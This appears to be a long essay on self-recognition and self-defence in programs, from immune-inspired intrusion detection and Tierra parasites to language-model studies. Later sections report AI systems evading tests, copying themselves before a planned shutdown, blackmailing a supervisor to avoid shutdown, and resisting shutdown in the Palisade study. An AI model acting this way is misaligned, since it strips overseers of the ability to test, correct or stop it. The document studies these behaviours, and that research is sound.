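A tag does not reveal whether someone has tampered with the rest of the program. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) took a method for detecting tampering from the immune system. T cells, a kind of white blood cell, get their receptors by a partly random process, so some bind to the body's own proteins. The thymus, an organ in the chest, destroys these cells before they circulate. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls the 1994 paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

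The method, negative selection, works like this:

1. Cut the data to be protected into strings of equal length. These strings are "self".
2. Generate a random string. Discard it if it matches any self string, and otherwise keep it as a detector.
3. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
4. Keep comparing the data with the detectors. Any match means that something has changed.

Suppose self consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. The candidate 1100 cannot be a detector because it agrees with 0000 in the last two positions. The candidate 1101 matches none of the self strings, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the new string agrees with 1101 in the middle two positions, so the detector detects the change without anyone needing to know about the virus in advance.

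How many detectors does this take? For strings of *l* symbols from an alphabet of *m* symbols, with *r* neighbouring agreements required, the chance *P* that two random strings match is approximately

```
P ≈ m^(-r) [ (l - r)(m - 1)/m + 1 ]
```

A run of *r* agreements has probability *m*^(−*r*) at any given place. It can start at the first position, which gives the 1 in the brackets. It can also start at any of the *l* − *r* later positions, just after a disagreement, which has probability (*m* − 1)/*m*. For 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, the formula gives 13/256, or about 0.051. This is slightly higher than the exact value, 0.0502, because the formula counts a pair of strings twice if they have two separate runs in common.

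A single detector therefore misses about 95% of random changes. But *D* detectors all miss the same change with a probability of only about (1 − *P*)^*D*, and 46 of them are enough to bring this below 10%. That number doesn't depend on how much data there is to protect. The work of finding the detectors does, because a candidate has to avoid matching every one of the *S* self strings:

```
candidates needed = D / (1 - P)^S
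```

Finding 46 detectors takes about 69 candidates with 8 self strings and about 7,900 with 100 self strings, or about 8,300 using the approximate value of *P* throughout. Forrest and colleagues checked the theory on random data, running 1,000 trials for each size of self with 46 detectors each time.

| Self strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed (average) | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
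| 8 | 69 | 69 | 8.5% |
| 40 | 361 | 360 | 10.7% |
| 80 | 2,833 | 2,872 | 11.6% |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 15.7% |

The effort required was close to the prediction. The predicted miss rate was 9.4% in every row, but the actual rate rose above that as self grew. A likely reason is that a large self rules out every possible detector for some altered strings.

Stricter matching greatly reduces the number of random candidates the program must test. That number is lowest when *P* is about 1/*S*. For 100 self strings, raising *r* from 8 to 10 reduces *P* to about 0.012. The program then needs about 197 detectors instead of 46, but it can find them among roughly 640 candidates instead of 7,900. Later researchers who applied negative selection to network intrusions still found that random search could not cope with the volume of traffic.

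Real infections were easier to catch than random changes. A virus called Timid adds 300 bytes to a program file, which alters many strings at once. In a file of 655 strings, two detectors caught it 73% of the time and ten caught it in all 100 trials. A change to a single instruction in a different program was much harder to catch, and 100 detectors caught it only 76% of the time. Forrest and colleagues also calculate that detectors spread across a hundred sites, one at each, would catch a random change at least 98% of the time. An attacker who got past one site would still face different detectors at the others.

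The method does not detect deletions. It would also miss a virus assembled entirely from the program's own strings, though cutting the data into different lengths at different sites makes such a virus much harder to build. Because matching works both ways, an alarm doesn't show whether the data or the detectors changed. More important for the question of agency, a person, not the algorithm, defines "self" by choosing which file to protect at a time when they believe it is clean.

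Many bacteria recognise invaders using something closer to a list of enemies. They insert fragments of an invading virus's DNA into their own genome and use these as templates for destroying matching DNA later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016) explains. Their offspring inherit the fragments. Evolving software could similarly save pieces of code that had damaged it. It would then need hardly any description of itself, beyond some way to avoid attacking its own list, but it would recognise only attackers that its lineage had already met.

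In *Genomic Intelligence as Über Bio-Cybersecurity*, Markose (2021) argues that defence against malicious code needs much more than this, including a stored representation of one's own code to compare with what is running. She points out that the thymus expresses about 85% of the genome, which exposes developing T cells to a thorough sample of the body. Her account fits vertebrates well but looks too strong as a general requirement, because bacteria defend themselves against viral DNA without anything so elaborate.

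### Attacks on self, forgeries and a self that changes

Every recognition system accepts some things it should reject and rejects some it should accept, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, compare a spam filter, which should let some junk through rather than withhold a real letter, with a server full of secrets, which should delay a legitimate user rather than admit an intruder. For a program that deletes whatever it classes as foreign, the greatest danger is deleting part of itself. If it checks 10,000 of its own components every hour and wrongly classes one in a million as foreign, it will delete a healthy component about every four days. Random damage to ordinary code is often fatal, so such a program might do better with no defence unless serious attacks came more often than every four days.

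One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second signal before acting, as T cells do. Schrom and colleagues describe a computer defence from 2000 that imitated T cells for this purpose. They also suggest letting several detectors of different sensitivity vote. Both methods give a real intruder more time before the program responds.

Parasites often forge or intercept the chemical signals that immune cells send each other. The body partly protects itself by acting on the sum of many noisy signals, so faking one achieves little. Software could similarly rely on many weak signs of identity instead of a single tag. This would also help members of a lineage recognize each other, since a relative with a few mutations would still show most of the signs.

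The hardest of these problems for evolving software is that the self changes. An ordinary program changes when its owner installs an update, and detectors made beforehand will treat the update as an attack. Schrom and colleagues suggest that defences should keep relearning what is normal, as the body keeps deleting self-reactive T cells after they leave the thymus. But a defence that learns from whatever is present can also learn to accept an intruder that changes things slowly enough.

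Every useful mutation makes a copy differ from its parent. If a program destroyed all copies that differed from it, its lineage would have almost no variation left and would stop adapting. Strict self-recognition could spread by selection and then slow further evolution. A population in which relatives tolerated small differences would keep evolving, but it would also tolerate parasites that resembled its members closely enough.

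### Does an immune system detect a self at all?

The programs above draw on a theory that many immunologists and philosophers now doubt. In the 1950s the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the immune system learns during embryonic development which molecules belong to the body, and that the cells that would react to those molecules disappear. The remaining cells react to foreign molecules. Negative selection is an almost direct translation of this idea into software.

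The immune system does not always attack what is foreign or spare what belongs to the body. It tolerates food, a fetus, and large populations of microbes, and some reactivity to the body's own molecules is normal. Adults also acquire new tolerances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no agreed definition of the immune self has emerged, and that some critics regard "self" as a metaphor for whatever the immune system leaves alone.

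One of those critics, the immunologist Polly Matzinger, proposed an alternative in 1994, the danger model, in which the immune system responds to damage rather than to foreignness itself. Cells that burst or come under stress release substances that activate nearby sentinel cells. The sentinels then present T cells with fragments of whatever is around, along with the second signal they need before they respond. Cells that die in the normal, orderly way do not activate the sentinels. The model explains why the body can tolerate harmless foreign material, and why many vaccines work poorly without an added irritant.

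The danger model has its own difficulties. Some immune cells respond directly to molecules typical of microbes, before any damage has occurred. Surgical damage can explain an early attack on a transplanted organ, but it is a less convincing explanation for rejection long after the wound has healed. The model also becomes circular and untestable if "danger" comes to mean anything that provokes a response.

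The philosopher Thomas Pradeu offers a third rule, continuity. He argues that the immune system reacts to rapid changes in the molecules it encounters and tolerates molecules that persist, wherever they come from. Here is what each rule would mean for a program that receives code from elsewhere.

| Rule | Harmless foreign code | A parasite that does no noticeable damage | A sudden change in the program's own code |
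|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed self | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Danger | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it unless damage follows |
| Continuity | Rejects a sudden arrival, accepts a gradual one | The same | Rejects it at first |

Defenders of the immune self reply that the concept still describes what immune systems mostly achieve, a fairly stable discrimination between self and non-self that protects a well-defined organism. Tolerating some foreign material doesn't refute this, just as admitting visitors doesn't erase a country's border. Moira Howes adds that a self can be real if it is understood as a process rather than a fixed substance. I can't easily think of an experiment that would distinguish her view from that of the milder critics.

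The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* also questions the word "recognise", which suggests someone who does the recognising. An immune system has no central processor. Its cells follow local rules, much as ants do, and their interactions produce the discrimination between self and non-self. Such discrimination alone is therefore poor evidence of agency, in a body or in a program.

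Telling self from non-self may help to make an individual. Pradeu argues that the immune system largely determines what belongs to an organism by tolerating some things and rejecting others. Others answer that tolerance has too many degrees to set a definite boundary. In software, whether a check helps to make an individual depends largely on what the program does afterward. A virus scanner that only reports changes is marking a boundary that already exists. A program that expelled some code, kept other code and came to depend on what it kept would be partly making its own boundary, which is closer to what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by individuality.

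### A swarm that collects the unfamiliar

A system can also use the distinction between self and non-self to let new things in. In *Artificial Immune System driven evolution in Swarm Chemistry*, Capodieci, Hart and Cabri simulated 300 particles that move rather like birds in a flock. A "recipe" sets properties such as how far the particles sense their neighbours, how fast they move and how strongly they keep together. Swarms with mixed recipes form rings, separate clusters and long tails.

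Every particle starts with the same seventeen recipes and tries one for four seconds at a time. It scores the result by counting how many neighbours share its settings and how many different settings are nearby. The score is highest when about half the neighbours share its settings and there are about five different settings nearby. Recipes that do at least as well as expected gain strength, and when several tie for first place, the particle averages their settings into a new recipe.

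The "self" is a separate collection that begins with the seventeen original recipes. The program measures how far each new recipe is from every recipe in the collection. It adds the new recipe if the nearest one is at least as far away as the two most similar originals were from each other, and otherwise discards it as too familiar. An immune system does the reverse and rejects what is unfamiliar. Over ten runs, the program classified 68 recipes as new.

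That result shows that a program can keep a growing record of what it has already produced, without a person judging each case. It reveals little about whether the immune machinery helped, because Capodieci and colleagues did not compare it with randomly generated recipes. They also chose the distance measure themselves. No particle uses the collection to protect itself, so "self" here is closer to "already known". The particles come closer to recognising copies when they count similar neighbours, which only requires comparing settings.

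### Language models and their own writing

Research on language models has mostly tested whether the models recognise their own output. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that several models could pick out their own summaries to some extent, and that those better at this tended to rate their own summaries more highly. Other results from that period conflicted. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it. Laine and colleagues found that only some models performed clearly above chance.

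Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Know Thyself?*. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts, answering yes or no to whether it had written each one and choosing each one's author from a list of the ten models.

| | 100-word texts | 500-word texts | For comparison |
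|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy, average | 82.1% | 72.3% | 90% by always answering no |
| Yes/no accuracy, range | 47.9% to 90.0% | 11.4% to 90.0% | 10% by always answering yes |
| Correct choice of author | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10% by guessing |
| Choices that named a GPT or Claude model | 94.0% | 97.7% | These wrote 40% of the texts |

A model can score below 90% accuracy and still be able to recognise its own writing. A model that labelled 80% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's as its own would be discriminating quite well, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its own texts it finds with how often its "own" labels are right, would be about 44%. All ten models had F1 scores below 30%. Together with their near-random choices of author, this is strong evidence that they failed to recognise their own writing.

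GPT-4.1 always named itself in the multiple-choice task. It would therefore have scored perfectly on a weaker test that used only its own texts, even though it recognised nothing.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they did so badly. They tended to credit good writing to GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they were partly judging quality. GPT-5 sometimes declined to claim a text because it was unsure, and sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist. It also took a phrase in a text by Gemini as a sign of Claude, although Gemini used that phrase most. The poor results had little to do with models not knowing their own identity, since nine of the ten named their own family correctly every time. Listing the possible authors beforehand also made little difference. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship, and models released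 since then may do better.

A model might also contain information about who wrote a text but not use it when asked. *LLM Self-Recognition* looked for this information in the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute as they process text.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used 8,192 news articles, each with one summary by a person and one by the model, and controlled for length. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of summary apart using the model's activations, even when the texts were very short. However, the classifier was an outside tool, and telling one's own text from a person's may only require telling machine writing from human writing. Testing whether a model recognizes its own writing in particular requires including texts by other models, as *Know Thyself?* did.

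Training also seems to matter. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery found that a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions recognised its own writing across several tasks, while the base model did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's activations that they could push to make it claim or disclaim a text, including texts it had not written. Because an outsider can induce a claim of authorship this way, the claim is about as trustworthy as a forgeable tag.

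These tests require explicit answers, but self-nonself discrimination only requires treating self and non-self differently. A model that gives higher marks to its own summaries because their wording is familiar treats its own output differently, even if it can't identify who wrote them. Bai and colleagues think familiar style explains such favouritism better than self-recognition does. If so, a model should favour any text in a similar style, including a good imitation from another source.

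### Recognising the model or the running instance

Suppose two instances of the same model run on different machines, and one writes a plan. If the other reads the plan and correctly identifies the style as its own, it has recognised the model but not its own output, because it did not write the plan. Tests based on style can't show whether an instance can tell its own output from another instance's, since instances with identical weights write alike.

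The closest evidence on recognising a particular run comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one experiment, researchers inserted a word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model denied it. When they also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. It was evidently checking the text against its own prior state, not only against its usual style.

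Even this would not single out an instance. If an operator copied a running agent along with its memory and activations, both copies would have the same record of having written the earlier text, so any check against that record would give the same result for both. They would differ only in what happened after the copying. A fair test would give two instances of one model different private histories, let each write something, and ask each to pick out its own text with the histories hidden. An instance that relied on style alone would choose correctly 50% of the time.

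An instance can recognise itself reliably only by something that copying doesn't duplicate. Each agent on Spore.fun had such a marker, its own wallet, but only because people had designed reproduction that way. If a program reproduced by copying everything it had, its offspring could tell themselves from their parent only by where they were running and what happened to them after the copying.

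## How can a program come to respond to threats?

Recognising an intruder helps a program only if the program then changes its behaviour. A threat response needs a variable that must stay within certain bounds for the program to survive, a sign that the variable may soon leave them, and an action that makes this less likely. The variable might be body temperature in an animal, while in software it might be the number of undamaged instructions, the money left to pay for computing, or the program's place in a queue for deletion.

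In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) uses "self-concern" to mean a system's tendency to return to such bounds after a disturbance. He adds that self-concern in this sense involves no beliefs or desires about oneself. He imagines an artificial agent that correctly identifies threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to keep them from damaging it.

Defences differ in how much machinery they need. A fixed defence is inherited and works the same way in every copy of a program. It may be always active, like a spare copy of important code, or a reflex triggered by a particular sign. A learned defence changes with experience, like the bacteria's store of viral DNA. Learning doesn't help against a danger that kills at the first encounter, unless survivors can pass on what they have learned. A program that anticipates harm acts on a prediction, which requires at least a crude model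 of what leads to what.

### When a defence pays

Suppose that danger arises in a fraction *p* of cycles and costs the program *L* if it does nothing. Its detector catches a real danger with probability *h* and raises a false alarm in a safe cycle with probability *f*. Each response costs *c* and always prevents the loss. The average gain per cycle is then

```
gain = p h L - c [ p h + (1 - p) f ]
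```

The first term is the loss the program avoids, and the square brackets contain how often it responds, rightly or wrongly. Suppose danger arises in 2% of cycles, responding to it prevents a loss of 1, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The program then avoids losses of 0.016 per cycle and responds in 11.4% of cycles. If each response itself causes a loss of 0.01, the program gains about 0.015 per cycle overall. If each response causes a loss of 0.2, it loses about 0.007 per cycle. It breaks even when each response causes a loss of 0.14.

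About six in seven of those alarms are false, but a program still benefits from responding to all of them as long as the loss from each response stays below 0.14.

A program that defended itself all the time would never miss a danger, but it would lose *c* in every cycle, for a gain of *pL* − *c*. When *c* is 0.01, the gain is 0.01 per cycle, which is worse than waiting for an alarm. Permanent defence does better only if *c* is below about 0.0045. Selection should therefore favour permanent defences when *c* is very small, triggered defences when it is somewhat larger, and no defence when it is large. The rarer the danger, the smaller *c* must be for a defence to be worthwhile. If danger arose in 0.2% of cycles instead of 2%, the break-even value of *c* for a triggered defence would fall from 0.14 to about 0.016.

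The formula leaves out how much the detector itself slows the program, which matters a lot for small programs. Adding eight instructions to an 80-instruction program makes it take about 10% longer to copy, whether or not a threat ever comes. If a cycle is one round of copying and the loss is one copy, the slowdown loses far more than the 0.016 of a copy that the detector could save.

### The arms race in Tierra

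Small programs had a great advantage in Tierra. The smallest to evolve there had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Programs still evolved defences, and the early defences did not make them longer.

The ancestor program in Tierra had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that he originally wrote it to debug the simulator. Programs in Tierra find code by searching for patterns instead of using numerical addresses. The ancestor marks its beginning with the pattern 1111, its end with 1110 and its copying routine with 1100. To reproduce, it locates its two ends, calculates its length, claims a block of memory of that size and runs the copying routine. No program can write in another's block, but any program can read or run the code there.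 When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program moves towards the head when it makes errors.

A single flipped bit produced a parasite by changing the pattern 1100 to 1110. As a result, the mutant found its "end" at the start of its own copying routine and calculated its length as 45. Its offspring had only those 45 instructions and could not copy themselves alone. But by searching for the pattern 1100, they could find a neighbour's copying routine and run that instead.

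The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and had little more than half as much code to copy. As the parasites multiplied, hosts became scarce, and many parasites could no longer find a copying routine within range. Each failed search counted as an error, and these errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations kept rising and falling in cycles.

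Some programs of 79 instructions could resist the parasite. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas the same parasite could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. In freely evolving runs, programs of this length stayed dominant for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite got past the host's defenses. Ray examined one that had descended in a single step from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing one. He tried fourteen other parasites of the same length against the same host and none could invade, so the extra length alone does not explain its success. In some runs, parasites overcame one kind of immunity by re-examining themselves before each replication.

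Other hosts went beyond resistance and exploited the parasites. Every program in Tierra has its own simulated processor, and a parasite reproduces by sending its processor through the host's copying routine. Normally the routine ends by sending the processor back to the parasite. Ray calls the hosts that exploited parasites hyper-parasites. In one that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions, the routine instead led straight into the hyper-parasite's own cycle of reproduction. The hyper-parasite also measured itself again after every copy, which wrote its location and length into whichever processor was running the code. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

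Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then took over. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each needed a neighbour to pass its processor back to the start of its own code. Eventually cheats of 27 instructions appeared between these neighbours and captured the processor as it passed.

None of these programs needed foresight. The first parasite came from one miscopied bit. The hyper-parasite runs the same instructions whether the processor is its own or a parasite's, so its defence works without detecting the parasite. The population responded to parasites over generations, but no individual program changed its behaviour. Ray did not foresee these developments either, and told the Messenger that the innovation surprised him.

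This is unusually good evidence about selection. The ancestor had no defences, resistant programs spread through inherited variation, and Ray tested the same parasite against resistant and ordinary hosts. But his tests involved particular pairs of programs, so they don't show how often a new run would follow the same course. Parasites do arise in systems other than Tierra, and Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg say that their emergence appears to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators.

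Parasites also kept Tierra's population varied. Ray let host programs of 20 lengths compete with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest kinds were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and repeated the run, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a population under attack may keep more of the variation that new defences could come from.

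### Avida organisms that stopped copying during a test

An accident in Avida produced something closer to a true threat response. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Avida's organisms can copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he didn't want this to confuse his results. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

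Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly the rest of the time.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Half of these mutants would die, but the test came only once, at the mutation, while the survivors benefited from faster copying in every generation. If the survivors left 10% more copies than their rivals in each generation, they would make up for the loss within eight generations.

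The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

The organisms that stopped copying had every part of a threat response. The test inputs were the sign, stopping was the action, and the copying rate had to stay below the parent's for as long as the test lasted. Yet they needed no notion of a test, of Ofria, or of deletion, and the organisms that relied on chance didn't even have to recognise when they were being tested. Ofria had deleted every fast copier that behaved the same way in both environments, so the fast copiers that survived were those that behaved differently in the test. Any filter that selects programs by their behaviour at a recognisable moment will favour programs that behave differently at that moment, if such variants exist.

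The story is an anecdote without figures, although Ofria's successive fixes worked somewhat like experimental controls. It also shows that we can infer little from evasion alone. A language model that behaves differently under monitoring may understand what monitoring is, or it may only have a habit triggered by some feature of the situation.

### Agents with a simple kind of fear

To find out what anticipation adds, one could compare agents that predict danger with agents that are the same in every other way. Gonçalves (2014), in *Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems*, made a looser comparison. His simulated agents move around a grid, feed on plants, fight each other for energy, reproduce when they have enough of it, and die when it runs out. The simpler type attacks any agent it meets. The other type first calculates how much energy a fight would win and lose it:

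```
fear = expected loss / (expected loss + expected gain)
```

An agent attacks only if its fear is no more than one half. For example, an agent that would lose 6 units and win 3 has a fear of 0.67 and doesn't attack.

When food was scarce, the simple agents died out in every run, after about 14 to 17 rounds on average. Gonçalves ran the simulation 10,000 times on each of eight grid sizes. The agents with fear could survive in the same conditions and sometimes built up large populations. With enough food, the two types could coexist, presumably because bad decisions then did less harm.

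But fear may have had little to do with this result. The fearful agents also moved towards the richest plant nearby, and stayed where they were if moving would have used up their last energy. The simple agents wandered at random, even when the next step would kill them. They also went extinct in harsh conditions when Gonçalves left out the fearful agents, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. Their reckless fighting or their bad foraging might be to blame, and only a version in which both types forage the same way could show which.

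Fear in this model determines only whether an agent starts a fight, but an agent under attack has to fight back however high its fear is. Gonçalves wrote the response himself and did not allow either type to mutate into the other. The simulation is therefore evidence about whether such a response would be useful once a program had it, but not about how likely it is to evolve.

### Warriors that a language model helped to breed

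In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. Unlike a program in Tierra, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code. Some warriors scatter lethal instructions through the memory, others fill it with copies of themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and to modify the successful ones. They named their method after the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea in biology that organisms must keep evolving just to hold their own against others that are also evolving. At every step, their fitness measure divides a fixed reward equally among the surviving warriors. In a duel, where the rewards total 2, a warrior that destroys the other exactly halfway through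 scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5. If both survive to the end, each scores 1. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving longer, and more still if it is the only survivor.

The team first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model defeated only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But each evolved warrior had adapted to the one opponent it faced during its evolution, and a typical one could win or draw against only 27.9% of the human-written warriors.

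Next, the team bred warriors in rounds, with each new warrior competing against champions from earlier rounds. In 96 separate runs, warriors became better on average at beating human-written warriors they had never faced. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in their results against these opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs.

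Generality increased even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. Extending the history of opponents from one round to ten led to 77% fewer cycles in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A population that adapts only to its latest enemy can easily lose its defence against an older one.

Warriors that ran many threads (parallel strands of execution) tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every thread to win. This fixed defence requires no detector, and it can work against an attack that the warrior's ancestors never encountered. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread widely through memory did better. One of the strongest evolved warriors won or drew against about 85% of the human-written ones.

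It is hard to say how much of the improvement was defence, because the fitness measure rewards destroying opponents as well as outlasting them. People also controlled the process much more than in Tierra. The team decided which programs would reproduce and asked the language model for changes that might improve performance, so the variation was closer to a programmer's guesses than to copying errors. Tierra is better evidence that defences can arise without help, but the Core War experiments are more informative about which defences to expect when enemies keep changing. Their results favour redundancy over defences that have to recognise an attack.

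### Do language-model agents resist being switched off?

A language-model agent can respond to a written message about something that has not happened yet, which is useless to a warrior or a digital organism. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents, for example, copied themselves on finding signs of a planned shutdown. Anthropic's model Claude 4 provided another example in 2025. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model, caused a stir because of one experiment. The model had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

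That is elaborate anticipation. But the emails gave the model both a reason to act and a way to do it, and the model could easily have learned this kind of plot from thrillers. The experiment shows that Claude 4 could produce a self-protective act, but not how often it would do so in less contrived circumstances.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of resistance to shutdown. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. These are the rates that Thorstad reports for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4:

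| Instruction about shutdown | Rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| No instruction to allow it | 88% to 95% in all three |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% in GPT-5, 2% in o3, 72% in Grok 4 |
| Comply even if this interferes with the current task | 67% in Grok 4 |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% in Grok 4 |

Thorstad does not find the alarming-looking results in the first row surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He regards most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance. He also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, in which a model would have done no harm by continuing to run. Newer models have replaced all three in the table and may behave differently.

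### Protecting the task or protecting oneself

An agent can resist shutdown without placing any value on its own existence. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is *g* if the agent does nothing and *f*, which is lower, if it interferes. Let *U* be the value, by the agent's own goals, of what happens if it keeps running, and *P* the value of what happens if it stops. Interfering at a cost of *c* is worthwhile if

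```
(g - f)(U - P) > c
```

This is again the cost-benefit rule for defence, which compares the reduction in danger multiplied by the loss with what the program gives up by acting. *U* could consist entirely of solved maths problems.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which Thorstad sets out and criticises. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. Given six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after a shutdown, it will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the button. In the simpler formula, this removes any penalty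 due to an aversion to interfering, so even a slight preference for continuing can be enough to make the agent interfere.

Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something revolting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but its preference changes once its owner asks it to let go. An agent could similarly prefer to continue its work in general but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. The disagreement is largely about whether training will produce agents with such conditional preferences, and the theorem cannot show whether it will.

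Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether unclear instructions caused the Palisade results. According to Thorstad, they started from the strengthened shutdown requests and told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out.

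The second result is more informative, because a model that was mainly trying to protect itself should have resisted more after learning that it faced permanent deletion. But the explanation also made it clearer what the people in charge wanted, so a strong tendency to follow clear instructions could have overridden a weak tendency towards self-protection. The tests are therefore evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in those models, but they cannot rule out a weak one.

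Grok 4's resistance is harder to explain by ambiguity alone, because it still resisted shutdown 67% of the time after an instruction directly addressed the conflict with its task. But resistance fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else, which suggests that Grok 4 had been giving the task too much weight. If self-preservation were the cause, changing the ranking of instructions should have made less difference.

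A sharper test would separate the agent's survival from the success of its task. Researchers could announce the shutdown after the last problem, or promise that another instance would complete the remaining problems. In either case, an agent whose only goal was to get the problems solved would have no reason to resist, but an agent protecting itself would have as much reason as before. Researchers could also vary whether the replacement was an identical copy or a different model. If the agent resisted only when the replacement was a different model, it would be protecting something broader than the running instance, such as the model or its line of copies.

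## When do separate programs start to cooperate, or to act as one?

Separate programs can evolve to help each other when enough of the help goes to programs that share the tendency to help. They start to act as one individual when they also reproduce together and no member gains much by multiplying at the others' expense. Experiments with digital organisms and simulated robots closely fit the condition for helping. Language-model agents now cooperate on a large scale, sometimes in ways their operators did not authorise, but there is no good evidence that selection among agents produced this cooperation.

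### Hamilton's rule and the cost of helping the wrong program

An inherited tendency to help others at a cost looks as if it should disappear, because programs that accept help without giving any will leave more copies. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such a tendency spreads instead. If an act of help costs the helper *c* copies and gains the recipient *b* copies, selection favours helping when

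```
r b > c
```

Here *r* is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same tendency than a random member of the population. It is 1 if recipients always carry the tendency and 0 if they carry it no more often than average. In animals, relatedness usually comes from family ties, but the rule requires only the statistical association.

How well programs recognise each other affects *r*. Suppose helpers make up a fraction *p* of the population and programs meet at random. A helper helps a fellow helper with probability *t*, and helps a non-helper by mistake with probability *f*. Helpers then receive help in a fraction *pt* of their meetings and non-helpers in a fraction *pf*, so being a helper brings in an extra *bp*(*t* − *f*). But a helper pays *c* whenever it helps, rightly or wrongly. Helpers do better when

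```
b p (t - f) > c [ p t + (1 - p) f ]
```

When *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *p* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.9, the left side is 0.27 − 0.3*f* and the right side is 0.09 + 0.9*f*, so helping spreads only if *f* is below 0.15. At *f* = 0.15, helpers receive 40% of all the help although they are only 10% of the population. Relatedness, *r*, is this excess divided by the largest excess possible, or (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/3. So *rb* = 1, which equals *c*, the break-even point in Hamilton's rule.

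The rarer the helpers are, the fewer mistakes they can afford:

| Helpers in the population | Helping spreads only if *f* is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.018 |
| 0.1% | 0.0018 |

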